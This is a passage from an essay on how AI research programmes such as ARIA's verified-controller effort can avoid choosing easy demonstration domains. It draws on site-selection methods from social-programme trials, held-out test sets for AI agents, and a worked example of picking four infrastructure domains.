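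The first-phase application teams could have provided the most direct evidence in this debate, because their job was to write models and specifications for domains beyond software. According to ARIA's programme page, one of these teams, SAILS, which works on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for the gatekeeper. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This suggests that specialists can describe at least parts of a messy commercial system mathematically, but it doesn't yet show that the descriptions are accurate enough for a proof based on them to ensure that medicines arrive on time.

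## How a programme can limit domain selection bias

Before choosing a domain, a programme can write down the claim its demonstration should support and the target domains that claim covers. This takes little effort and mainly helps prevent conclusions broader than the demonstration supports. An easy waterworks is a fair test of the claim that verified controllers can run at least one water system, but it is clearly not enough to support a claim about infrastructure in general. If the programme also writes down the pass mark, it can't lower it later without people noticing.

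The evidence for this remedy comes from trials of social programmes. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, recommends that researchers testing a teaching method first define the population of schools and then choose schools to match it. Researchers usually run the trial where they can, then describe the result as valid for "similar" schools without explaining what "similar" means.

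A programme can still draw up a list of target domains that suits its method. If it leaves out hospitals because they are hard to model, its demonstrations may represent the list perfectly but mislead anyone who cares about hospitals. Using a list that somebody else compiled, such as a government's list of critical infrastructure, makes it harder to tailor the list to the method.

The programme can also publish the domains it rejected and its reasons. This too protects inference, because outsiders can compare the chosen domains with the others. Allcott made this kind of comparison for microfinance, using a database of 1,903 lenders. Those that had hosted randomised trials differed from the rest on six of eight characteristics. For instance, they were older and larger. Knowing about the bias also helps people allow for it. In simulations by Gechter and colleagues, running trials at the most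 promising sites did less harm when policymakers took account of how researchers had chosen the sites.

Because ARIA published its reasons in 2024, readers can see that its cybersecurity showcase is close to a domain it had ruled out. But published reasons may not be the real ones, and a list of rejected domains won't include any that nobody thought of. Companies may also object to a public explanation of why their field was unsuitable.

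### Choosing domains by a rule

Drawing domains at random prevents the programme from favouring easy ones. This removes the bias on average, but a small sample can still be unrepresentative. If 20 of 100 target domains are easy, a random sample of four will include no easy ones about 40% of the time. Gechter and colleagues found that a trial at one random site could bring almost no benefit, because the site might differ greatly from the rest of the country.

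Tipton's method reduces the role of luck by spreading the sites over known differences:

1. List every school in the population, with characteristics that might change the effect of the teaching method.
2. Use a computer to sort the schools into groups with similar characteristics.
3. Give each group a share of the trial in proportion to its size.
4. Within each group, rank the schools by how close they are to the group's average, and invite the most typical first. If one refuses, invite the next.

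Tipton applied this to a completed trial of a mathematics programme in 73 Texas schools. She sorted the state's 1,713 eligible schools into nine groups by 26 characteristics. The trial had included no school from one group, which consisted of small schools, many of them rural, with more low-achieving pupils. A sample chosen by Tipton's method would have matched the eligible schools better than the trial's sample did on most characteristics, even if the first 50 schools in every group had refused.

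In *Selecting Districts and Schools for Impact Studies in Education*, Litwok, Nichols and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial many times to compare ways of choosing schools. Drawing districts at random, then choosing schools either at random or for being typical, gave the most consistently representative results. According to *Site Selection When Participation is Voluntary*, a summary by IES, the American agency that funded the research, both random and balanced selection beat deliberate selection even when many sites refused to take part. These results are encouraging, but education trials usually have 20 to 60 sites, while an AI programme may have four domains.

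With so few sites, it matters more exactly where they are. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, treat the choice like the problem of where to build fire stations. A town that can afford k stations wants to keep the total distance from each house to its nearest station as short as possible. In their version, the stations are trial sites and the houses are all the places where a policy might apply. The distance C(i, j) is the most that the policy's effect could differ between site i and place j. Researchers choose the set S of k sites that minimises

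Σ_j min_{i ∈ S} C(i, j).

Suppose five domains differ only in how unpredictable their surroundings are, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, and that lower scores are easier. A choice of domains is better when the total distance from each of the five scores to the nearest chosen score is smaller. The best single choice is the domain that scores 3, with a total of 2 + 1 + 0 + 5 + 6 = 14. The domains that score 2 and 8 are a best pair, with a total of 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. The two easiest domains have a total of 0 + 0 + 1 + 6 + 7 = 14, so by this measure they are no better than the domain that scores 3 alone.

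Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, if effects can vary a lot between places, this rule minimises the worst-case loss, among non-random choices, from adopting or rejecting the policy in the wrong places. They applied it to a scheme in Bangladesh that taught rural families to receive money by phone from relatives working in the city. Researchers had first tried the scheme on a fairly long migration route from a poor district to Dhaka, partly because the scheme looked promising there. From 41 routes, the rule selected a more typical one, which was in the middle half of the range on 12 of 13 characteristics.

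They also used the rule to choose six of 15 European countries for a survey experiment on immigration. Two of the six, Sweden and Switzerland, were useful only for conclusions about themselves, and the rule picked them because no other country resembled them closely. A programme that spreads its sites out can therefore spend a third of its budget on unusual cases. If sites differ in cost, researchers can add the costs to the total distance, so that the rule picks an expensive site only if it improves coverage enough to justify its price.

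Finding the exact optimum may not matter much. Gechter and colleagues used a different method to pick two of the Bangladeshi routes, and their pair ranked 455th of 820 pairs by the k-median measure but was just 17% worse than the best. That comparison can't show which pair would have led to better decisions, because it uses differences between routes rather than measured effects on all of them.

For AI, the harder problem is measuring the distance between domains, because nobody knows which differences between a power grid and a hospital most affect a verified controller. Montiel Olea and colleagues warn that the choice of sites is sensitive to how researchers weight such differences, and Olsen notes that these methods need data about every eligible site. In a simulation in *AExGym* (2024), a standard "optimal" design did worse than random site selection at predicting whether an effect would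 be positive or negative elsewhere, and it stopped improving as it added sites.

### Adding a domain where the method may fail

A programme that already has an easy flagship can learn a lot from a very different domain. To learn how an effect varies, *From Local to Global* (2019) recommends adding the sites least like those already studied, because existing evidence is worst at predicting results there. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* has researchers name in advance the difference that most threatens their conclusion and choose sites to guard against it. For verified controllers, that difference might be how much the system depends on human behaviour, so the programme could add a busy road junction to a list of pumping stations.

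This helps with inference and directs effort towards the method's weaknesses. But the outcome should be uncertain. Gechter and colleagues call a place marginal if there is at least a 25% chance that the policy is worthwhile there and at least a 25% chance that it isn't. In Pakistan, choosing the best pair of trial sites instead of the worst produced 8% more benefit across all places, but 41% more across marginal ones. In places that weren't marginal, the trials were unlikely to change the decision. A programme would similarly learn very little from a domain where everyone expects failure.

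Demonstrating in a difficult domain risks a public failure. The programme might also give that domain its least experienced engineers and half the money, then blame the domain for poor results. Giving each domain the same budget would make the comparison fairer.

### Keeping some domains unseen

AI researchers often hold back some tasks until they have finished improving a system. This prevents scores on those tasks from rising through repeated adjustment to the same test. The scores also give a better indication of how the system would perform on other tasks, if the held-back tasks are different enough from those used to improve it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve language models, lets the agents study detailed results on one set of tasks but scores a separate set only after the last round. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize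 from Them* (2026) sets tasks aside before the agents start learning and switches off learning while the agents attempt them. Agents that learned to fix their own mistakes had trouble applying the lessons to other tasks.

*DarwinX* (2026) describes a method for improving an agent's harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Its developers improved the harness on 94 tasks, froze it, and then tested it on 41 others. The agent solved 28 of these, up from 25 with the original harness. The procedure is sound, but the gain could easily be luck. Even if the new harness solved every task the old one did, so that only three results changed, all three would favour the new harness by chance one time in eight.

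Unseen tasks are also weak evidence of performance in other domains if they closely resemble the familiar ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on 41 types of electrical engineering problem, with one public and one newly generated case of each. The agent Codex averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised the public answers. But every new case belonged to a type that the agents could already see, and scores this close to the maximum barely distinguish the best agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses a stricter test, training an agent in one environment and testing it in others where the possible actions and their consequences may be quite different.

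A programme building controllers could do the equivalent by keeping a whole domain hidden from its engineers until their tools are finished. The engineers would still have to write a specification and a world model for it, so "no tailoring" is too strict, but the programme could fix the amount of tailoring beforehand, for example at two engineers for three months. This would help to show how much of the flagship's success came from years of adjustment. The main drawback is that if the engineers revise their tools after the test, they need another unseen domain.

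### Separate teams, outside testers and deadlines

A programme can give exploratory research to a separate team with its own budget, which stops demonstrations from absorbing the effort meant for research. The best evidence is Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's vehicle for slow experiments, but it is only one case, and Carnegie Mellon also had strong researchers. A separate team costs money, and its results may never reach the people building the demonstration. Funders may also cut the team when budgets shrink, because it has nothing to show visitors.

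A programme can make its tests less biased by having outsiders set them, as DARPA did for speech recognition and ARIA does with its central attacking team. A developer who writes the test can unintentionally avoid known weaknesses, while an outsider has less reason to avoid them. But outsiders need time to understand the system, and they may test it too leniently if they hope for more work from the same funder. Outside testing also does not correct a biased choice of domain.

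A programme can limit lock-in by setting in advance a date or result at which it will drop a domain. For example, if no operator agrees within 18 months to try a controller, the programme moves the money to the next domain on its list. A funder can change course quickly, as ARIA did when it cancelled its machine-learning competition, though ARIA acted on a fresh judgement and not a preset rule. A deadline can also stop good work too soon. A strict rule in 2000 might have ended the neural-network research that succeeded in 2012.

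A rule for dropping domains can even increase selection bias. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) analyses small trials that must pass a statistical test before anyone funds a larger one. If researchers care only about passing, their best choice of site depends on where they expect the largest effect and what each site costs, not on how much they would learn there about other places. A team that will lose its funding after one failure has the same incentive to pick an easy domain, so somebody else should choose.

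### Four demonstrations for one claim

Suppose a programme can afford four demonstrations and wants to claim that its verified controllers are useful across infrastructure. It lists 20 target domains and sets the same pass mark for each. An operator must run the controller for a year without any breach of the specification, then choose to keep it. The programme sorts the domains into four groups of five, with examples such as these:

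| | Few people affect the system | Many people affect the system |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable surroundings | Pumping stations, canal locks | Level crossings, metro platforms |
| Unpredictable surroundings | Wind-powered grids, flood barriers | City traffic lights, ambulance dispatch |

It could choose the four easiest domains, all from the top left, or draw one domain at random from each group. The same number of successes would then support very different conclusions:

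| Successes | Four easiest domains | One random domain from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | The method works in at least 4 of the 20 | Best estimate 20 of 20, and at least 10 with 95% confidence |
| 3 of 4 | It works in at least 3 | Best estimate 15, and at least 6 with 95% confidence |
| 2 of 4 | It works in at least 2 | Best estimate 10, and at least 3 with 95% confidence |

Each lower limit for the mixed choice is the smallest number of suitable domains that could give the observed result at least a 5% chance. If only nine of the 20 domains were suitable, the chance of four successes would be at most 3/5 × 2/5 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 3.8%. With ten it could be as high as 5.8%, so the limit is ten. This assumes that one demonstration is enough to show whether the method works in a domain, which is generous.

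The programme cannot make such a calculation from the four easiest domains, because it had no chance of choosing the other 16. It would see four successes whether the method worked in all of the other 16 or in none of them. A failure would be more informative, because a method that struggles with canal locks will probably struggle with city traffic.

The mixed choice is likely to look worse than the easy one. Suppose the method suits ten domains: all five in the easiest group, three and two in the middle groups, and none in the hardest. The easy choice will then produce four successes out of four. The mixed choice will produce two on average and cannot produce four. Two successes would lead to the correct estimate that the method suits ten domains, but they would be harder to present to a minister.

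### When an easy first domain is defensible

A programme that reports failures in two of its four demonstrations may be cancelled before its researchers can learn from them. DARPA's director needed applications that Congress could picture before he could fund Strategic Computing, and many new programmes are in a similar position.

Li and colleagues make a statistical version of this argument. In their model, a small trial has to pass a test before a large, representative trial can follow. If the small trial mixes groups that respond strongly with groups that hardly respond, the average effect may be too small to detect, and a useful policy will not reach the large trial. With a very small budget, studying a single group is better.

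They illustrated this with a trial of 6,320 lower-achieving American pupils, which tested lessons on how people can develop their abilities. They assumed that the expected effect was two to four times as large in the most promising type of school as in the others, then calculated how best to design a smaller trial in advance. With fewer than 323 pupils, the best design uses only the most promising schools. With more than 823, a representative sample does better than using only those schools, and with about 2,000 it is close to the best possible design.

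This is a good reason to start small programmes in one favourable domain, but only if the large representative trial follows, because that trial can reveal policies that worked only in the promising schools. AI programmes often have no equivalent. ARIA, for example, dropped its planned second phase for power grids and other physical systems. In the model, the best single group to test isn't always the one with the largest expected effect, because its results should also help to predict what will happen elsewhere. An easy domain that resembles many others is therefore a better start than an easy but unusual one.

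An easy first domain is therefore defensible when the programme makes only an existence claim about it and has already set aside money for domains it won't choose for being easy. In the infrastructure example, the programme could start with the domain it drew from the easiest group, announce that success, and continue with the other three. It should commit the money for those three before the first result, because a popular success will create pressure to spend the money on a larger pumping station instead.
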